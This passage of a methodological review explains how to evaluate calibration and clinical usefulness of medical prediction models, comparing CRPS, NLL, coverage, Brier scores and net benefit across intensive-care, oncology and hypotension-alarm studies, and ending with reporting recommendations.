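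These problems don't necessarily affect the ranking of the models, because rescaling every model's score in the same way leaves the order unchanged. But they make it impossible to judge calibration from the size of the scores. Readers also can't subtract entropy from NLL, because the paper reports entropy only for performance status and NLL only for cell counts.

### Heart-rate scores that are almost equal

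The second test used about 12,000 intensive-care stays from a public dataset, PhysioNet 2012. The models took the first 24 hours of each stay as input and forecast the next 24 as normal distributions. The table shows their CRPS values, which are evidently on a standardised scale.

| Vital sign | SDE | ODE | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.4779 ± 0.0139 | 0.4890 ± 0.0141 | 0.4793 ± 0.0119 |
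| Mean arterial pressure | 0.2031 ± 0.0029 | 0.2071 ± 0.0054 | 0.2009 ± 0.0007 |
| Body temperature | 0.0910 ± 0.0012 | 0.0931 ± 0.0029 | 0.0975 ± 0.0006 |

Aslanimoghanloo and colleagues describe the SDE model as better calibrated for heart rate and temperature because its CRPS was lower. For heart rate, its CRPS was 0.0014 (0.3%) lower than the LSTM's, a difference about a tenth the size of the variation shown for either model.

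Differences this small reveal little about calibration. If a normal forecast has the right mean but a standard deviation 10% too small, its expected CRPS rises by only 0.3%, yet its 90% intervals contain 86% of outcomes. If the standard deviation is 32% too small, the expected CRPS rises by 3%, about the size of the ± figure for the SDE model, and the 90% intervals contain only 74% of outcomes.

The temperature result is more convincing because the SDE model's CRPS is 6.7% lower than the LSTM's. But its RMSE is also 3.7% lower, so much of the gain may come from better predicted means, and the paper doesn't separate calibration from discrimination.

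The heart rate results even show a slight sign of miscalibration. The expected CRPS of a calibrated normal forecast is 0.564 times its standard deviation. Across many calibrated forecasts, the average standard deviation can't exceed the RMSE, so the mean CRPS can't exceed 0.564 times the RMSE. All three models exceed this limit by 3% to 5%. The SDE model, for example, has an RMSE of 0.8193, which gives a limit of 0.462, but its CRPS is 0.478. This is weak evidence, because the excess is close to the variation in the scores and could disappear if the reported RMSE is an average of each patient's RMSE.

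The paper plots 95% intervals for one simulated patient and one intensive-care patient, and describes the uncertainty estimates for the intensive-care patient as calibrated. It would have been easy to check this directly, but neither the results nor the appendices give the share of outcomes inside such intervals, or any PIT result. The SDE model may be well calibrated, but the published results don't show that it is.

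### Good scores with low coverage

*Causal Longitudinal Prior-Fitted Networks for Counterfactual Outcome Prediction* reports both scores and direct checks. Its model forecasts how an outcome would change under a planned series of treatments. The researchers trained it entirely on artificial data, then applied it without further training to simulated patients with cancer, with HIV or on warfarin, and to real intensive-care records. The table shows its results for forecasts one step ahead.

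| Data | NLL | CRPS | PIT error | Coverage of 80% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | −0.711 | 0.082 | 0.029 | 70.3% | 78.1% |
| HIV | −1.310 | 0.039 | 0.037 | 75.3% | 84.9% |
| Intensive care | 0.938 | 0.336 | 0.019 | 72.7% | 83.6% |
| Warfarin | −1.976 | 0.021 | 0.036 | 86.3% | 93.4% |

The CRPS for intensive care is nearly nine times that for HIV, but the coverage of 90% intervals is almost the same. The HIV intervals miss 15% of outcomes instead of 10%, which a reader who saw only the HIV scores might not notice. The intensive-care forecasts have the worst CRPS and NLL but the lowest PIT error. The researchers acknowledge the low coverage and say future work should improve how the model carries uncertainty forward.

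The table leaves out longer forecasts, where coverage may be worse. To forecast five steps ahead, the model predicts one step, treats the predicted mean as if it were the observed value, and repeats. The final distribution therefore omits uncertainty from the earlier steps. Suppose a measurement changes at each step by an independent normal amount with a standard deviation of 1. After five steps the true standard deviation is 2.24, but this method would give 1, and its 90% intervals would contain 54% of outcomes. In the cancer data, the model's normalised RMSE rose from 0.167 at one step to 0.385 at five, so the omitted uncertainty could be large.

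### Tumour size in 26 patients

*Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration* forecasts the change in a lesion's estimated volume between one CT scan and the next. It compares four ways of producing a distribution: a Gaussian process, which bases its uncertainty partly on similarity to earlier cases; Monte Carlo dropout; an ensemble of five networks; and a single network with the same error spread for every lesion. These are the results before any conformal adjustment, averaged over repeated training runs:

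| Method | RMSE | NLL | PIT error | Coverage of 95% intervals | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.517 | 0.799 | 0.073 | 94.7% | 2.45 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.474 | 0.805 | 0.113 | 100% | 2.88 |
| Ensemble | 0.427 | 0.648 | 0.071 | 99.7% | 2.30 |
| Same spread for all | 0.451 | 0.709 | 0.098 | 99.7% | 2.44 |

The Gaussian process had the coverage closest to 95% but the second-worst NLL. The ensemble had the best NLL because its predictions were more accurate, even though its 95% intervals contained nearly every outcome.

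The test set contained only 38 lesions from 26 patients, too few to determine whether the models are well calibrated. The Gaussian process's intervals contained 36 of the 38 outcomes. Even if the lesions were independent, its true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 99%. Perfectly calibrated 95% intervals would contain all 38 outcomes about 14% of the time, so full coverage is weak evidence that intervals are too wide. Chance alone would produce an average PIT error of about 0.05. The study properly treats its ten training runs as repeated tests on the same patients, not as 380 separate cases.

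The widths are on a logarithmic scale, which makes them look small. A width of 2.30 means the upper end of the interval is ten times the lower end. An oncologist would learn little from a forecast that a lesion's volume will be within a tenfold range, even if the coverage were perfect.

Conformal adjustment made most of the intervals even wider. With 19 calibration patients, the method had to use the largest of their 19 error scores to set a 95% interval. The dropout intervals already contained every test outcome, but the adjustment widened them from 2.88 to 3.28, which corresponds to a 27-fold range.

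### Equal CRPS, different intervals

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction via Bayesian Uncertainty Weighting for Hierarchical Healthcare Data* (Amiri Shahbazi, Baheri and Azadeh-Fard, 2026) predicts length of stay for 61,538 admissions to American hospitals. It compares intervals from a Bayesian model with and without conformal calibration.

| Method | CRPS | Coverage of 95% intervals | Interval width (days) | Interval score |
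|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 2.04 | 14.1% | 0.75 | 95.0 |
| Bayesian with conformal calibration | 2.04 | 94.3% | 15.99 | 35.5 |

The two CRPS values probably describe the same underlying distribution, not the two sets of intervals. If so, they don't show that CRPS can miss very poor calibration. The interval score does use the intervals, and it differs clearly between the methods.

The researchers conclude that even well-calibrated Bayesian uncertainties can produce intervals with very low coverage, but their figures suggest that the intervals with 14% coverage came from the model's uncertainties before correction. The correction raised the model's average standard deviation from 0.19 to 2.71 days. A 95% normal interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so the corrected values would give intervals about 10.6 days wide. The reported width is 0.75 days, which matches the uncorrected 0.19.

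The original standard deviation of 0.19 days was also far too small to describe individual patients, since the predictions had an RMSE of about 6 days. It probably reflects uncertainty about the average stay of similar patients and omits most of the variation between them.

The study checked coverage among easier and harder cases. Ordinary conformal intervals contained 95.0% of outcomes overall but only 81.7% in the fifth of patients with the highest predicted uncertainty. Combining the intervals with the Bayesian uncertainties raised coverage in that group to 90.9%.

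### Calibration in models of intensive care

Two papers from November 2026 present models that simulate or forecast the course of intensive-care patients, and both compare predictions with outcomes. In *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care*, the model's 80% intervals at 72 hours initially contained only 65.5% of observed values across 14 variables. Recalibration on separate data raised this to 81.4%, although intervals that are too narrow for some variables may still be offset by intervals that are too wide for others.

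The same study shows the difference between ranking patients and estimating their risks. When the model predicted death in intensive care from information available at admission, its AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen patient who dies receives a higher risk than one who survives) was 0.797. Yet its Brier score was 0.005 worse than that of a forecast that gave every patient the overall death rate. A calibrated model that ranked patients this well should have beaten that forecast, so the result points to miscalibration, unless it arose by chance. With 24 hours of observations, the AUROC rose to 0.874 and the Brier score was 0.019 better than the simple forecast's.

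*ICare-DT* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a digital twin, a model of an individual patient that updates its forecasts as new measurements arrive. Among 11,498 stays, its forecast of death within 48 hours had an AUROC of 0.798, but the average predicted risk was 0.23%, or about 26 deaths, and the actual rate was 2.6%, or about 300. Part of the gap arises because the forecast covers only deaths that happen before a chosen vital sign crosses a threshold. A clinician who read it as the total risk of death would underestimate that risk by a factor of eleven.

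The twin's forecasts of vital signs crossing their thresholds were much closer to the observed rates. The average predicted risk was 91% to 105% of the observed rate up to 12 hours ahead, but only 68% to 89% at 24 and 48 hours, a decline that checking only short horizons would have missed.

### Glucose alerts and vital-sign intervals

Overconfidence can delay warnings. *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes* (2026) shows a case in which predicted glucose stayed above the threshold for hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) while the patient's actual glucose fell below it. The interval of one standard deviation around the prediction extended below the threshold, so an alert based on the interval could have detected the episode.

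Such an alert works as intended only if the stated standard deviation is right. With a calibrated normal forecast, it sounds when the risk of hypoglycaemia reaches 16%. If the stated standard deviation is half the true value, the alert does not sound until the risk reaches 31%. The study's coverage plots showed that one of its models was overconfident, and the researchers described that model's uncertainty estimates as poorly calibrated.

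Wang and colleagues also used the PhysioNet 2012 data, but they evaluated 95% intervals by coverage and width instead of CRPS. They penalized coverage by its squared distance from a target of 95.1%. Intervals that contain 90.2% of outcomes get the same penalty as intervals that contain all of them, so the penalty doesn't show whether a method is overconfident. Their main comparison also rescales each measure from best to worst, which shows the methods' order but not the coverage a clinician could expect.

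### How often do papers report calibration?

Reviews of clinical prediction models find that many studies never check calibration:

| Review | Studies | Reported calibration |
|---|---|---|
| *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* | 169 | 12 (7%) |
| *Before Sepsis Strikes*, on sepsis after abdominal surgery | 45 | 9 (20%) |
| *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease* | 69 | 31 (45%) |

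The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the reviews cover different kinds of study and define calibration reporting differently. The sepsis review counted explicit calibration analyses; including studies with any information about calibration raises its figure to 12 of 45. The kidney review counted some studies that used Brier scores. The cardiovascular review accepted any calibration metric, and its table of leading models includes Hosmer-Lemeshow p-values. Neither a Brier score nor a Hosmer-Lemeshow p-value establishes calibration on its own, so the share of studies that directly compared predicted risks with observed frequencies may be even lower.

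The kidney review found that calibration checks appeared mostly in studies that predicted future outcomes and often accompanied stronger validation. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* reports that models for deep vein thrombosis could have similar AUCs but substantially different calibration, so a paper that reports only discrimination may hide an important difference between models.

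These reviews mostly cover predictions of an event's risk, not of whole distributions for measurements such as blood pressure. Digital twins often forecast such measurements, and Li and colleagues cite a review of digital twins in which only 2 of 149 studies mentioned verification, validation and uncertainty quantification.

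## What should be checked before a forecast guides treatment?

Suppose an alarm sounds in intensive care when the forecast gives a patient more than a 10% chance of a mean arterial pressure at or below 65 mm Hg in six hours. The patient in septic shock has a forecast mean of 72 mm Hg. With the correct standard deviation of 8 mm Hg, the chance is 19% and the alarm sounds. An overconfident standard deviation of 4 mm Hg lowers the chance to 4%, so the alarm does not sound.

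The same error would make no difference to many other patients. With either standard deviation, the alarm would stay silent if the forecast mean were 95 mm Hg and sound if it were 62. The two models produce different alarm decisions only when the forecast mean is between about 70 and 75 mm Hg. Calibration therefore matters most for patients whose risk is near the threshold at which staff change treatment.

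### Net benefit

Net benefit measures the quality of decisions at a chosen threshold *t*:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of true positives (here, alarms for patients who become hypotensive), FP is the number of false positives, and n is the number of patients. A threshold of 10% implies that staff would accept up to nine false alarms to catch one patient who becomes hypotensive, so each false alarm offsets one-ninth of a true one.

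The table applies this to 1,000 patients from the hospital unit described earlier, where outcomes vary around each patient's expected pressure with a standard deviation of 8 mm Hg. About 159 patients have a final pressure at or below 65 mm Hg. The first three models use the correct expected pressure for each patient but different standard deviations.

| Forecast | Expected CRPS (mm Hg) | True alarms | False alarms | Net benefit |
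|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of 8 (true) | 4.5 | 138 | 378 | 0.096 |
| Standard deviation of 4 | 4.9 | 87 | 122 | 0.073 |
| Standard deviation of 3 | 5.1 | 71 | 82 | 0.061 |
| Marginal forecast | 5.6 | 159 | 841 | 0.065 |

A net benefit of 0.096 is equivalent to catching 96 hypotensive patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. The marginal forecast assigns every patient a 16% risk, so it triggers an alarm for all of them. The model with a standard deviation of 3 has a better CRPS than the marginal forecast, yet it leads to worse decisions than treating everyone as high risk.

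A decision curve shows the net benefit of using the model, treating everyone and treating nobody (always zero) at each threshold. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) calls a model clinically harmful if, at some threshold, its net benefit is lower than that of the better of the other two policies.

Van Calster and colleagues found that, at the 10% threshold for more extensive surgery, the ovarian tumour model ADNEX flagged 414 of 434 women with malignant tumours and 164 of 460 with benign ones. Its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894)/9 = 0.443, compared with 0.428 for operating extensively on everyone. The difference is equivalent to sparing 13 in every 100 women unnecessary extensive surgery without missing any more cancers.

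Recalibrating ADNEX lowered its Brier score from 0.133 to 0.118 but raised its net benefit only from 0.443 to 0.444. Judging from the published error rates, recalibration moved about 118 women above the 10% threshold, of whom 13 (11%) had a malignant tumour. That share is close to the threshold, so by the doctors' weighting it made little difference overall which operation these women had.

### Why a better average score can bring worse decisions

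At threshold *t*, the average loss from wrong decisions is

L(t) = t × FP/n + (1 − t) × FN/n

where FN is the number of patients who have the event but whose stated risk is below the threshold. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that net benefit equals the incidence minus L(t)/(1 − t). The two measures therefore always prefer the same model at any one threshold.

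The Brier score and log loss add up such losses over all treatment thresholds, and the CRPS adds up Brier scores over all possible values of the outcome. For the blood-pressure alarm, the CRPS therefore includes decisions about pressures of 50 or 110 mm Hg and treatment thresholds of 1% or 90%, although the staff use only one pressure and one threshold. A model can do well enough at other pressures and thresholds to outweigh its errors at the ones the staff use.

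In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) showed this with two miscalibrated models of an event that affects 20% of patients. The models ranked patients identically, but one understated the log-odds of the event by 1 for every patient and the other overstated them by 1. The log losses below follow from their formulas.

| | Brier score | Log loss | Net benefit at 10% |
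|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model | 0.139 | 0.44 | 0.124 |
| Model that understates risk | 0.154 | 0.49 | 0.099 |
| Model that overstates risk | 0.171 | 0.52 | 0.116 |
| Treating everyone | 0.800 | infinite | 0.111 |

Both proper scores prefer the model that understates risk, but using that model at a 10% treatment threshold is worse than treating everyone. Assel and colleagues conclude that the Brier score doesn't measure clinical value. Flores and colleagues accept that an average over all thresholds includes implausible ones, so they propose averaging the loss only over the range clinicians consider reasonable, such as 5% to 20%. This keeps the advantages of a proper score when doctors disagree about the exact threshold.

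Net benefit doesn't average well over thresholds because its formula divides by 1 − t, so its scale changes with the threshold t. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* that pooling it therefore requires extra assumptions about costs. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) similarly notes that net benefit can be meaningfully compared between two models at one threshold, but not for one model across many thresholds.

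Plotting the loss at every threshold avoids pooling. Dimitriadis and colleagues call this plot a Murphy curve. If one model's curve is lower everywhere, that model does better on every proper score, and every decision maker should prefer it. If the curves cross, the choice depends on the threshold. Millard and colleagues suggest adding a curve for the highest net benefit that recalibration could achieve, which shows whether a model needs recalibration or better predictors.

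### Recommended measures

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. They asked whether each measure is proper, and whether it either assesses statistical performance alone or takes proper account of the costs of wrong decisions. Seventeen measures met both criteria, 14 met one, and the F1 score met neither. The final version of their review, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), recommends reporting four things:

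- the AUROC, for discrimination
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted risks, separately for patients who did and did not have the event

They consider the Brier score and log loss acceptable but not essential, and more useful for comparing models than for judging one. They advise against classification accuracy and F1, which can give a wrong model the better score at clinical thresholds. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, give an example from cancer detection in which the more specific test had the higher F1, even though missing a cancer was much worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

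The AUROC can't replace the other checks. Dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but doctors would then advise even women at very high risk against extensive surgery.

These recommendations apply to a blood pressure forecast once it has been turned into a risk, such as the chance of a pressure at or below 65 mm Hg. If clinicians will see the prediction interval, the evaluator also needs to check its coverage.

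### Objections to net benefit

Doctors often disagree about the threshold, the predicted risk at which they should act. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) argue that nobody can act on a predicted risk without choosing one. The evaluator can show the range of plausible thresholds, which for ADNEX was 5% to 40% after discussions with clinicians from several countries.

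The threshold should also reflect how well the treatment works. In one of the guide's examples, a drug to prevent heart attacks causes an equally harmful side effect in 1% of patients. If the drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks, its benefits and harms balance at a heart attack risk of 10%. If it prevents a fifth, they balance at 5%.

Net benefit also leaves out the cost of running the model. To account for it, a hospital can estimate how many patients it would be willing to test with a perfect model to find one case, then subtract the reciprocal of that number from the net benefit. If it would test 500 patients, it subtracts 1/500, or 0.002.

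There is less agreement on whether net benefit needs a confidence interval. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023) argue that a doctor must choose a policy today and should choose the one with the highest expected benefit, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. In their example, a prostate cancer model has a net benefit of 0.167 at a 10% threshold, compared with 0.157 for biopsying every man. The difference is equivalent to avoiding 9 biopsies per 100 men. With 600 patients, its confidence interval just includes zero. At a 7.5% threshold, a study would need about 12,000 patients to have a reasonable chance of a significant result.

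Their argument is strongest when the hospital could adopt either policy with little money or staff time. But installing a model takes both, and a hospital can usually wait for more data. They themselves recommend further validation when the interval includes substantial harm, so reporting the interval seems sensible even if nobody uses it as a pass-fail test.

Net benefit can't replace a calibration plot. At a 10% threshold, it counts stated risks of 11% and 90% the same way, but a patient deciding whether to have an operation would weigh them differently.

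### Fix the decision, then test the model on new patients

Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should be based on the consequences of treatment rather than on which value gives the best statistics. Efthimiou and colleagues recommend writing down the patients, outcome, setting, users and decision before developing a model.

A comparison of two prostate cancer models shows why a model's usefulness for the decision should be checked first. In a 2023 paper by Vickers and colleagues, the Sunnybrook model had an AUROC of 0.67 and some miscalibration, while the PCPT model had an AUROC of 0.61. Neither was more useful than biopsying every man with a raised blood marker unless the risk threshold for biopsy was above 30%, and few men would want their risk to be that high before having one. The choice between the models therefore mattered little to the biopsy decision for most of these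 men.

The next step is to test the model on patients from other hospitals and later years. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model's AUROC was 0.63, although the developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Wong and colleagues also judged its calibration poor.

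Many prediction models are never tested on external data. *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research* (Costa, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 prediction studies. Only four used external data, and five reported no validation on separate observations.

Van Calster and colleagues cite early advice to include at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller of two groups, those with the event and those without it. Checking the alarm depends on the number of patients with stated risks near 10%. With 100 such patients, the observed frequency has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a true risk of 19% but not one of 13%.

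### Check calibration at the threshold and in subgroups

The confidence band on a calibration plot should be narrow around the treatment threshold, even if it is wide elsewhere. For the blood-pressure model, the evaluator can also select patients with a predicted risk between 5% and 15% and compare their average predicted risk with the share who became hypotensive.

Errors in subgroups can cancel out even at the threshold. Suppose a model gives 200 patients a 12% risk, but the true risk is 20% for the 100 who have kidney disease and 4% for the others. The average is correct, but the patients without kidney disease receive unnecessary treatment. If the model gave everyone 9% and the true risks were 15% and 3%, the patients with kidney disease would miss treatment they needed.

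*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) describes a subgroup error in a deployed model. American health systems used the algorithm, which predicted medical costs, to choose patients for extra care. Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs, but at the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 18% to 47%. A calibration check against costs would have missed the problem, because costs were a poor measure of need.

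Good calibration in every subgroup does not prove that a model improves decisions in each one. *Fairness Gaps Persist in Clinical AI Metrics* (2026) reports that clinical utility gets little attention in fairness assessments.

### Compare the model with a simple rule

The Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) was the first commercially available AI model for predicting low blood pressure. It analyses the arterial pressure waveform, produces a score from 0 to 100, and by default sounds an alarm at 85. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* (2025) cites a pooled AUROC of 0.89 for predictions 5 to 15 minutes ahead.

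That figure may be misleading, according to the same review, because the developers used information about the outcome to select the training data. As a result, the model learned mostly that current pressure predicts hypotension. In 100 surgical patients, the index and current mean arterial pressure had a rank correlation with a magnitude of 0.99.

A blood pressure alarm might work as well as one based on the Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI). *Hypotension Prediction Index Software Compared with Standard Advanced Haemodynamic Monitoring* (2025) notes that an HPI of 85 corresponds to a pressure of about 72 to 76 mm Hg, and suggests that treating at that pressure might be as effective. *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery* (2024) describes a study of 33 patients in which the HPI alarm was on 98% of the time when pressure was 70 mm Hg or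 lower.

Trials show that HPI-guided treatment benefits patients in one respect, by reducing hypotension. *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* reports a randomised trial of 99 patients in which the median time-weighted depth of hypotension was 0.16 mm Hg with HPI guidance and 0.50 mm Hg with standard care. The HPI group also had more hypertension. *Predictive ability of hypotension prediction index and machine learning methods* pooled nine studies, with 364 patients in each group, and also found less hypotension with HPI guidance.

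These comparisons were with standard care, so they can't separate the value of the index from the value of treating earlier. To separate them, a trial would need to compare HPI with an alarm set at about 73 mm Hg. *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) uses suitable measures for comparing the two kinds of alarm: warning time, the share of alarms followed by hypotension, and the share of hypotensive episodes missed.

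### Run the model silently, then monitor it

In a silent trial, the model makes forecasts from live data but staff don't see them. The hospital can then count how many alarms would have sounded, how early, and for whom. It can also find problems that may not show up in old records, such as delayed laboratory results or loose sensors.

*Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy* (2026), an observational study of critically ill patients on blood-filtering machines, reports a median of 41 HPI alarms an hour, 23 of them false. When a true alarm sounded, the average pressure was already 63.4 mm Hg, below the limit of 65. Hypotensive episodes that followed an alarm within 15 minutes began after an average of 103 seconds, which leaves staff little time to act.

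A model's performance can also change after deployment. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), Wong and colleagues counted alerts from the Epic model in early 2020. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%, and the daily number of alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Many patients were sicker, so the increase doesn't prove that the model had become miscalibrated. To find out, hospitals would have had to compare predicted risks with outcomes.

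The hospital can compare expected and observed events each month. If a calibrated model gives 500 patients an average risk of 16%, about 80 should have the event, and the count would seldom fall outside 64 to 96 by chance. If the count were 110, the hospital should investigate before recalibrating the model, since the cause might be a faulty sensor or a change in how staff record pressures. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total, so the hospital should also check patients near the threshold and those in important subgroups.

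### Treatment changes the outcomes

Forecasts are harder to monitor once staff act on them. *Blood Pressure Management Using the Hypotension Prediction Index During Paraganglioma Resection* describes five HPI alarms in one patient. Hypotension followed both of the alarms that staff did not act on, but only one of the three that they did. An evaluator who ignored treatment would count the other two as false alarms, although staff may have prevented hypotension in both cases.

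The same problem can make a good model look miscalibrated. Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk of hypotension without extra treatment, the model correctly predicts 40%, and treatment halves the risk. After deployment, staff treat all 100 and only 20 become hypotensive, so the model appears to overstate the risk twofold. If the hospital recalibrates the forecast to 20% and its alarm threshold is 25%, the alarms stop, staff no longer give the treatment, and 40 in every 100 such patients become hypotensive.

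A harmful model can also look perfectly calibrated. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) call such forecasts harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose a model predicts that 70% of a group of cancer patients will die within a year, and doctors withhold treatment because the outlook is poor. If 70% die without treatment but only 50% would have died with it, the forecast is exactly right and has led to 20 extra deaths per 100 patients.

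A forecast should therefore state what treatment it assumes, such as "if current treatment continues". Data from the silent trial are useful because the forecasts could not have influenced care, though ordinary treatment still affected outcomes. After deployment, a hospital could show alarms for a random half of patients if an ethics committee considered this acceptable. It could then check whether the forecasts were still calibrated in the other half, and compare the two halves to see whether the alarms improved outcomes.

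### Reporting guidelines and regulation

TRIPOD+AI (2024) is the main reporting guideline for clinical prediction models. Researchers who follow it specify and justify their performance measures, such as discrimination, calibration and clinical utility. They also report performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and the results of any recalibration. Their papers should therefore contain most of what a reader needs to judge an event-risk model. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a companion tool for assessing a study's quality, risk of bias and applicability.

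Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Providers must declare that accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The article doesn't prescribe a metric, so a hospital may be given only an AUROC, which doesn't measure calibration. The Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after they reach the market.

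Under the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on predetermined change control plans (2024), a manufacturer can describe planned changes to a model, the tests each change must pass and the likely risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Regular recalibration could fit such a plan if the manufacturer specifies the data, method and acceptance criteria in advance.

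### What to report beside each score

| Score | Details needed to interpret it | Checks to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | Unit, any rescaling, number of simulated values and formula; separate results for each variable and time horizon | PIT histogram; coverage and width of intervals at several levels; CRPS of the marginal forecast and a simple baseline |
| NLL | Scale of the outcome, how the density was obtained, any minimum probability, and treatment of impossible readings | Mean entropy of the same forecasts; PIT histogram and coverage; patients who contribute most to the score |
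| Predictive entropy | Unit, number of categories, and whether it is a sum or an average | NLL of the same forecasts; calibration check; error rate at each level of referral, if used for referral |
| Brier score or log loss | Incidence of the event and score of a model that always predicts it | Calibration plot with a confidence band, overall and by subgroup; AUROC; distribution of predicted risks |
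| Censored NLL or weighted Brier score | Length of follow-up, amount of censoring and assumptions about it | Calibration plot at the time that matters for treatment, with Kaplan-Meier estimates |
| Net benefit | Treatment threshold and the clinical reason for it | Numbers of true and false positives; results for treating everyone, treating nobody and a simple rule; calibration near the threshold |
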